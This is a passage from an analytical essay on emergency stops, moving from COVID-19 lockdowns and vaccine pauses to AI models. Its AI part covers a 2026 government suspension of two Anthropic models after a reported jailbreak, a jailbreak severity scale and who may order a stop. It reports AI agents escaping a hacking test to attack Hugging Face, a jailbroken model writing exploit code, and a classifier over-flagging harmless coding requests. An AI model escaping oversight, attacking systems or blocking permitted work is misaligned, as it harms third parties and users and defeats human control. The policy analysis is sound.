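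A more serious criticism comes from Wood and colleagues, who worked backwards from dates of death to dates of infection and found that new infections in England were probably falling before the lockdown began. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started gave a similar result. In the model Knock and colleagues used, infections rose until the eve of the lockdown. But when Wood and a colleague rebuilt that model with fewer restrictions on how contact between people could change, and with some different rates of disease progression, infections peaked earlier.

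If this is correct, it weakens the case for the compulsory lockdown and may strengthen the case for acting early. In that case, people's own caution and the voluntary measures of March 16 had already turned the epidemic around, and the same change a week sooner would have prevented many infections. It is uncertain how much of that change a government could have brought forward, since people were also reacting to alarming news from Italy. The inquiry rejects the view that the lockdown was a mistake.

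Acting early can also shorten the measure. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate modelling study, estimates that starting both the voluntary and compulsory measures a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths and cut the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Such models have overestimated deaths before. One predicted about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave if the country distanced without a full lockdown, but fewer than 6,000 people died.

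None of the four governments had decided when or how the first lockdown would end, a fault it shared with the swine flu programme.

### Pausing two vaccines in 2021

Regulators had a chance to do better the following year, when a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot appeared in people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on March 11, 2021. Germany did so on March 15, after seven cases of clots in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million people vaccinated, when about one would have been expected. France and Italy suspended it the same day. On March 18 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and Germany, France and Italy resumed using it the next day. Denmark kept its suspension and dropped the vaccine altogether in April.

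In the United States, federal agencies recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on April 13, after six similar cases among 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later, by which time they had found 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million doses. The pause let them warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

Confidence in both vaccines fell. In a YouGov poll that March, more than half of French and German respondents called the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, many more than in February. After the American pause, the health research organisation KFF found that 46% of adults were confident in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, compared with 69% for each of its two rivals. The clots would have frightened people even without a pause, so the polls cannot show how much of the fall the pauses caused. American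 vaccinations of all kinds slowed from mid-April, but Johnson & Johnson had supplied less than 5% of doses, and many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already received a dose.

Estimates of the deaths are no more certain. Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) ran simple simulations for France and Italy in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2* and concluded that interrupting vaccination would kill more people than the clots, even on pessimistic assumptions about the side effect. A four-day pause does much less harm than that if clinics quickly make up the missed appointments and people still turn up.

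The argument for pausing vaccination is that the public will trust a regulator that visibly reacts to bad news. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for this. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, frank information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated. The experiments tested messages rather than pauses, however, and a regulator can be frank about a risk while vaccination continues.

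Britain did roughly that on April 7, when it kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine but offered people under 30 an alternative. The Winton Centre, a risk communication group at Cambridge, had compared the vaccine's benefits and harms by age for a period when few people were infected. Vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 serious clots. For people in their sixties, the figures were 14.1 and 0.2. A pause for everyone would have withheld the vaccine from the older group, who were at much greater risk from the virus. Denmark could drop the vaccine with less risk because it had few infections and other vaccines on the way, and its health authority said it would have kept using it in a worse epidemic.

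### When a measure grows more costly: school closures

A few days without a vaccine or school do little lasting damage, but some measures become much more harmful the longer they continue. *COVID-19, school closures, and student learning outcomes* (Jakubowski, Gajderowicz and Patrinos, 2025) compared international test results for 15-year-olds before and after the pandemic. Mathematics scores fell by 14% of a standard deviation, or about seven months of learning, and fell further where schools had closed for longer.

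Closures don't explain the whole loss, since mathematics scores also fell sharply in Swedish schools, which mostly stayed open for this age group. The loss may not have grown steadily either. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that a deficit of about a third of a school year opened early in the pandemic and then persisted.

In March 2020 nobody knew how much children spread the virus, and closing schools for three weeks to find out was reasonable. That reasoning did not automatically justify keeping them closed for another ten. By summer governments knew that children themselves were rarely in danger, and the missed lessons were adding up.

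### A ladder for AI

An authority responsible for a hosted AI model can order closer monitoring, limit one function, restrict access to approved users, or stop the model completely. Each of these steps should come with an answer to Alexander's question.

| Step | What the provider must do | Reason to move up | Reason to move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Watch for a named kind of misuse and report daily | Misuse appears, or a second test confirms the danger | Further tests and use show nothing |
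| Limit on one function | Switch off or filter the dangerous function | Users get round the limit, or the danger appears in other functions | The provider repairs the flaw and outsiders fail to break the repair |
| Restricted access | Serve only approved users | Approved accounts leak, or the model does harm without a malicious user | New safeguards hold up under outside attack |
| Full stop | Withdraw the model | | The danger proves false, or a smaller step would contain it |

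Officials do not have to start at the top of the table and work down. If harm doubles every three days and they spend a week on each of the three smaller steps, the harm will be 128 times as large by the time they stop the model. Britain ended up in lockdown by working through smaller steps in this way. The right first step depends on how likely the danger is, how fast it grows and how much of it each step would block.

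In the earlier example, withdrawing the model would cost $200 million, and the danger, if real, would do $25 billion of preventable damage, spread evenly over a month. Switching off one function for the month would cost $20 million. Suppose a test will show in three days whether the danger is real, and the authority will withdraw the model for the rest of the month if it is. The table gives the average total cost of each first step, including both the measures and any preventable damage that still occurs.

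| First step | Danger 2% likely | Danger 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop for a month, no review | $200 million | $200 million |
| Full stop, reviewed after three days | $24 million | $110 million |
| Limit on one function that blocks all the harm | $6 million | $92 million |
| Limit on one function that blocks half the harm | $31 million | $717 million |
| Monitoring only | $54 million | $1,340 million |

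A limit that works is the best choice in both columns. But if the limit blocks only half the harm, a full stop that the authority reviews after three days is better, even at 2%. Most of the saving comes from the review. Without it, the full stop costs eight times as much at 2%.

These figures assume that a stop does the same harm every day, although some users, such as emergency call handlers, would suffer most in the first hour. Small steps also carry a political risk, because ministers may choose one that looks like action and then leave it in place when the evidence justifies a stronger one.

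Deleting a model's files does not belong on the ladder of reversible steps because nobody can undo it, just as Denmark could not undo its 2020 cull of farmed mink. Most of the ladder is also useless for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The reversible step for open-weight models comes before release, when the developer can still hold the files back for a month.

### China's emergency framework and company policies

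China already has a graded plan for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a guide that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also adopts the four phases that China uses for floods and epidemics: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

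Unlike the ladder above, which grades measures, the Chinese guide grades incidents by severity. Matching the response to severity discourages officials from treating a small fault as a catastrophe. But severity is clearest after the damage has begun, so officials who wait until they are sure of it can respond too late.

Companies' frontier safety policies start earlier, with a developer saying in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will add if a model has them. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. Zhang and colleagues want China to require them as part of its prevention and monitoring phases. A voluntary Chinese framework from July 2025 already works similarly. The developer adds protections and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line", and further development or release can be stopped if the model crosses a "red line".

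Both countries have used the smaller steps. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after a fault, and left the rest of the model running. In early 2026 Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and one official body warned that the agent might delete emails and other important data. Regulators could not withdraw OpenClaw because it is open-source, but they could tell organisations under state control how to use it.

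A voluntary policy is weak because the company can remove its most demanding step. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company cannot solve a collective problem by stopping alone. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never prompt a response. The European Union's code of practice and laws in California and New York now expect large developers to have safety frameworks, but the developers still write their own.

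A test that detects a danger does not show how to respond to it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the American government to write a response plan for each kind of AI emergency, set the triggers in advance and rehearse. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, Wasil adds that AI emergencies differ from one another more than pandemics do and that scientists understand them less well. A single sequence of steps will therefore not suit every danger. Restricting access to approved users may stop a terrorist from getting help with a weapon, but it would not stop a model that had copied itself to other computers. In that case, the useful first step would be for the companies that own those computers to cut off the model's access to them.

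## Stopping only what is dangerous: the June 2026 order against two AI models

An authority can limit a stop to one function or one group of users only if the provider can apply that limit. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The model for general use was offline for about 18 days. The department did not publish the order, though reporters obtained copies. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic or people close to it.

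### From June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both are built on the same model, which the company describes as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted organisations look for flaws in their own systems before criminals find them. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and officials had not objected.

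Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe in *The week that changed AI* how the news reached the government. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

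On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to one of them. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that the requirement applied until further notice and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States,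 including those employed by Anthropic.

More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by June 16 the talks had ended without agreement. Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the fault, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

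Some websites wrongly reported that Fable 5 returned around June 18, possibly because an Anthropic executive predicted that day that the models would be back within days. On June 22, when Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended, Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) withdrew its own report of a return.

On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), also restored access for those organisations' foreign employees and for Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline until the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and it returned worldwide on July 1. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work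 with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had been the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's case on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a serious jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. He said the government then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the fault. Other officials called the order a last resort.

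Officials had some reason to take the warning seriously. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money from an unnecessary scare, although it also competes with Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the order, said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws, all previously known and all within reach of other public models. It added that probably no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later disclosed that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The company gave that task to eight less capable models, and all eight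 could do it.

The first statement did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic lists exploit development among the uses that Fable 5's safeguards should block, so the safeguards had arguably partly failed, even if the result gave attackers nothing new.

The most important question in the dispute is whether weaker models could do the same, because the answer determines e in the threshold formula, the share of the harm that the order could prevent. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, e was close to zero and no probability of danger could justify the stop. But if the jailbreak gave access to hacking skills that only Fable 5 had, e might have been large, and leaving the model online for two more weeks could have meant missing an emergency.

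Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the flaws Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about what the jailbreak might have produced against harder targets, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to the model. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The government published no technical findings that would let outsiders check either account.

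The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to repair the fault. The company says that the government gave it only verbal evidence and that the order contained no specifics. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Anthropic kept the models running until the written order came.

It is not certain which danger the order addressed. Reuters saw a copy, and its report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026), says Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. A jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards was not a reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which was designed without some of those safeguards.

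Officials were separately worried about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut the company off promptly when asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable 5's release.

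Politics may also have influenced the decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted the company. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that the administration was not restricting other companies' models because none had reached Mythos's level. That distinction is reasonable if the government was concerned about the model's full ability, but weak if it was concerned about what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

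### What the stop cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That may be the number who could have used it, but the model had been out for only three days, and the company didn't say how many people depended on it. Anthropic's older models remained available. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* reports that British lawmakers observed that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline, but gives no figures for the harm.

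Three days is long enough for some customers to come to depend on a new model without choosing to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns about business software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company could have lost a working tool because its supplier had switched to Fable 5 that week.

The organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems had more to lose. By June 16 the open letter had over a hundred signatories, who argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster said that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers learned to use such models fully, and that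 the order shortened that time.

No one quoted in these reports measured the loss. The best figures are in Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* and concern an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Mozilla, where Krikorian is chief technology officer, used it to fix 271 bugs in one release of Firefox. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them.

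Those numbers show that the model was useful, but not how much protection its users lost during two weeks without it. They also suggest that the loss was uneven. Open-source projects had repaired only 6% of the flaws they already knew about, so finding more in June might have made little immediate difference to them. A bank or software company with engineers ready to make repairs would have lost more. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing repairs at organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 with repairs at similar ones that never had it.

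Allied governments and foreign companies learned that the US government could cut off a model they used without warning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". The administration was trying to protect its own national security staff from the same kind of disruption. The article points out that a week before the order, the administration had issued a memorandum meant to prevent any company from disabling an AI system those staff depend on.

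Maldonado expects foreign customers to move towards Chinese open-weight models, which would shift some of the harm to systems the United States can't control. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), a Deutsche Bank analyst warns that the controls would be bad news for American technology companies if they were more than temporary. Both forecasts are plausible, but European governments were already trying to rely less on American technology, so a later fall in sales would not by itself show what effect the order had.

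One drawback of the order remained after the models came back. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. It stops the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic says that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and these are then answered by Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

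Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, but even a small increase would affect many people. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day, for example, flagging one more in every 200 would add 50,000 false alarms daily. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, those false alarms inconvenience users for almost no extra safety.

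### What a narrower order would have needed

Export law distinguishes people by nationality, but the danger Sacks described came from one of the model's functions. By using that law, the government chose a scope that matched neither the danger nor Anthropic's technical systems. It could conceivably have issued any of four narrower orders.

| Order | What it requires | Position on June 12 |
|---|---|---|
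| Exclude foreign users | Proof of status for each person, including people who reach the model through another company's software | Anthropic had no reliable check |
| Serve only approved organisations | A vetted list, with access tied to it | Mythos 5 already worked this way; Fable 5 did not |
| Limit one function | A filter that recognises the function and resists jailbreaks | Filters existed, but Amazon had got past one |
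| Repair by a deadline | Details of the fault, an agreed test and monitoring in the meantime | Anthropic knew of the fault, but the two sides had agreed no test |

Nationality is hard to check. A business may send requests on behalf of thousands of employees and customers, and an AI agent may send them without a person involved. Anthropic would have had to make every business customer check its own users. Passports alone would not be enough, because export law does not treat permanent residents as foreign. Even with a perfect check, a foreign intelligence service could use an American's account while a British hospital remained locked out.

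Tiered access was the obvious choice for Mythos 5. The government could have suspended only the roughly 50 organisations it had not approved. Two weeks later it adopted something similar, though only for American organisations, and Maldonado treats this as proof that narrower options existed. Officials had approved the other 111 organisations only weeks before the order, which weakens any argument that they needed the two weeks to assess whether the model could reach the wrong hands.

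For Fable 5, restricting one function would have been more practical than vetting the general public. Its classifiers already blocked some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and Anthropic can make them stricter. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to the older model until it repaired the fault. People using Fable 5 for translation or medical research would have noticed little difference.

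A jailbreak might have got past the wider filter too, so outsiders would first have had to test it by attacking it. The filter would also have blocked some legitimate requests from programmers, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it.

Maldonado's preferred order would have given Anthropic the time that software companies usually get to repair a flaw. Whoever finds the flaw tells the company in confidence, the company has a fixed period to repair it, and regulators step in only if the repair fails. Ninety minutes is enough to switch off a hosted model but not to train and test a new safeguard. Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it detect jailbreaks, so it could have searched for signs that anyone else had used this one. That search would have provided a reason to allow more time or, if it found an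 attacker, to stop the model at once.

A short stop of Fable 5 was defensible given what officials knew that Friday, because they had a credible report about a dangerous ability and no quick way to judge it. But the most important test, whether weaker models could produce the same results, needed only days. The government could have stopped Fable 5 for three days, run that test jointly with Anthropic and Amazon, and left Mythos 5 available to its approved users. That would have covered both dangers officials described with far less disruption, provided that officials acted on the result.

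### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points.

| Point scored | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do as much with existing tools | It does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
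| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or only a trusted person knows it | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level, for example when no quick fix is possible, but may not lower it.

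Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The June jailbreak would be level 0 on Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do the same work, but near the top of the scale on Sacks's. The scale usefully shows where they disagree, but the draft names no one to settle the disagreement. Anthropic and its partners sell AI models and would generally benefit from low scores, so an outside assessor should at least check the scores.

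Adding the scores can also mislead. A jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly, but is broad, easy and public, could outscore one that gives expert help with a single devastating attack. Assessors can partly correct this by raising a level. Because they can't lower one, the scale tends to produce fewer missed emergencies but more false alarms.

Comparing each model with existing tools creates another problem. If three companies' models are equally dangerous, each company can point to the other two and score its own jailbreak at zero. That score is right when a regulator is considering an order against only one of the models. But a regulator that could restrict all three would need to know how much harm that would prevent, which the scale does not measure.

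The draft also does not link any level to a stop order, though Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. The scale leaves out how many people are likely to attack and how much harm a stop would do. A level 3 jailbreak might justify withdrawing a model used mainly for entertainment but not one that runs hospital systems. The draft covers only hacking, so it would not help with a jailbreak that let someone make a biological weapon. It would not have addressed the risk that Lutnick cited either, because a foreign intelligence service with approved access to Mythos 5 would not need a jailbreak.

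### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic carried out the order in under five hours because both models were hosted. Around the same time, according to Krikorian, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released the capable open-weight models Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2. None of the four narrower orders would work on such a model after release. There is no account to check or suspend, users can remove the safeguards, and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. An authority could order websites to take down the files and cloud companies to stop running them, but that would slow casual users, not people who already had a copy.

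Krikorian concedes that the open models may not match Mythos and that a control on a hosted model can gain time. It is hard to say how much. In a simulated cyberattack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, a difference too small to show which was better. Extra time is most valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, but the June order took away one of the tools they were using for that.

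Maldonado would require the government to show that no open-weight or foreign model has the same ability before it restricts a hosted American model. Officials should check for such models, but a strict requirement goes too far. An open-weight model with that ability might still need expensive computers and expert users, while a jailbroken hosted model would offer it to anyone with a web browser. It would be better to compare how many attackers could succeed with and without the hosted model.

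Maldonado would have evaluators test open-weight models before publication. They would need to test each model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.

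## Who may order a stop

The Commerce Secretary issued the June order because export law happened to give that office a power it could use within hours. Rozenshtein considered this legally plausible. But according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises Rozenshtein's argument, the United States has no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, the government should use its power over frontier models. A country that wants such a framework must first choose who decides. The company running a model can act fastest but loses money by doing so, while a court is more independent but may take months.

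### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that an off switch is useless until the law settles what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

All four questions are easy to answer for the red button beside an escalator. It stops the steps, anyone may press it, and the danger is easy to see and takes no training to recognise. Even so, when a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, people walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

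In an oil refinery, the person who notices a danger may not be the right person to order a shutdown, because an abrupt shutdown can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

Deciding who may order a stop is harder for AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act as well as answer. Perez lists six places, usually controlled by different companies, where someone could stop an agent: the model, its connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. If the provider stops the model, other systems may still carry out instructions the model has already sent. If a cloud company shuts down the agent's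 program, someone can start it again elsewhere, and neither step reverses payments the agent has already made.

Knowledge of a danger is just as scattered. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking abilities, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face knew about the danger first, but it could protect only its own systems and could not switch off the agents.

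### How often harmful systems keep running

Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

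In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in one of five ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone had the means and the authority to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. Technology was missing more often than legal authority in cases of physical harm (51 of 64) and cases involving agents (30 of 35). A new legal power would therefore do little about a dangerous robot unless the law also required its maker to build in a way of stopping it.

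This is good evidence that people often fail to stop harmful systems, but the 80% figure exaggerates the problem. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child, who was scraped, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. The study doesn't count that as a stop. It also doesn't consider whether stopping a system would have been worth the cost, so even the 340 cases in which someone had the power to stop a system and didn't use it are not all missed emergencies.

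The database's more basic limit is that it records harms, so it would not normally include an order that shut down a harmless system or a stop that came early enough to prevent any harm. It can show that missed emergencies occur, but not whether they are more common than false alarms.

Some of the coding is also shaky. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The finding that the missing element was usually legal authority depends heavily on one rule, which put deepfakes and similar content in that category. Perez acknowledges that no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance, so another researcher might have classified many of those cases as technical.

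### Five possible decision-makers

The ratings below are judgments drawn from the cases in this section and earlier ones, not measurements.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Minutes to hours | Knows the model best, but often not the people who depend on it | Loses revenue by stopping | Acting too late |
| Outside evaluator | Days, if it already has access | Knows the test results, but sees little of everyday use | Needs the company's cooperation, but gains a reputation by finding faults | Raising an alarm that nobody acts on |
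| Regulator | Hours to weeks | Relies on the company for most of its facts | Fears blame for a disaster more than for lost benefits | Waiting for proof, then stopping too much |
| Head of government | Hours | Second-hand | Answers to frightened voters | Overreacting after a scare, or refusing an unpopular step |
| Court | Days to years | Hears only what the parties present | Mostly independent | Acting too late |

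Operators usually have the power to stop their own systems. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began producing racist posts. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article from NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a customer's service if the law forbids it or if providing it becomes materially more expensive. The terms also exclude liability for the customer's losses. A company could therefore use the same clause to respond quickly to an emergency or to cut off a hospital to save money. A British customer can't avoid this by having the model hosted in Britain.

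Operators have no obligation to order a stop. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying the development or release of a dangerous model, but not for halting one that is already running.

Outside evaluators have even less power. Under the EU AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office an alert about a general-purpose model, but only the Commission can compel the company to provide access to the model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with employee-level access and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do so. The arrangement is voluntary, and it allows evaluators to publish warnings but not to order a stop.

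An evaluator can be useful without having the final say, as long as it can force someone else to decide. Perez proposes that if a business that uses AI systems produces credible evidence of a danger, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned answer by a deadline. The same rule would suit evaluators, because the regulator couldn't ignore a warning, but a company's critics wouldn't gain the power to close it.

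Regulators can move quickly when the law lets them act alone. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, China grounded the model on March 11, 2019, Europe's regulator followed the next day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration did so on March 13, before anyone had established the cause. Aviation regulators can get information from sources other than the manufacturer, including airlines' own engineers, flight data and independent accident investigators. An AI regulator has few such sources. For example, a bank that uses an AI model can't inspect it, so both the bank and the regulator depend on what the developer tells them.

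A head of government can bring agencies together and deal with other countries, which may matter if a danger crosses borders, but also faces the most political pressure. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should be paused. Under such pressure, a leader may order a stop to look resolute, as Maor described, whatever the evidence. Presidential control also doesn't guarantee coordination. A June 2026 executive order gave AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge, and the order against Anthropic came a week later from the Commerce Secretary, who was not one of the five.

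In the United States, a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site. Only a federal judge can, at the request of the Secretary of Labor. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to sixty days, when going to court is impracticable. The Clean Air Act's approach suits an AI emergency better, because damage could spread while lawyers prepare a case. Courts have ordered many stops, including one of a facial recognition system in the São Paulo metro in 2022, but they depend on someone bringing a claim. They are better placed to review an emergency order soon after it takes effect than to issue one.

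### Emergency powers in blockchains

The best data on how the choice of decision-maker affects an emergency come from blockchains, which are financial records kept jointly by many computers. Programs on these networks hold large sums, and thieves who find a flaw in one can empty it in minutes. Many networks keep emergency powers to interfere with transactions, even though they advertise that nobody can.

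*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies these powers by scope and authority. Their scope can be the whole network, a single currency, application or feature, or only named accounts. Authority can rest with a few people who hold the necessary digital keys, a council with a limited mandate, or the whole community, by vote.

They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601 of them. Someone used one in only 130 of those, or 22%, which is close to Perez's result for AI. But those 130 cases involved $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion at stake, so people mostly acted when the sums were large. Perez's count may obscure a similar pattern because it weights a child's scrape the same as a fatal crash.

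For 52 of the best-documented cases, Elem and Talmon compared the three kinds of authority.

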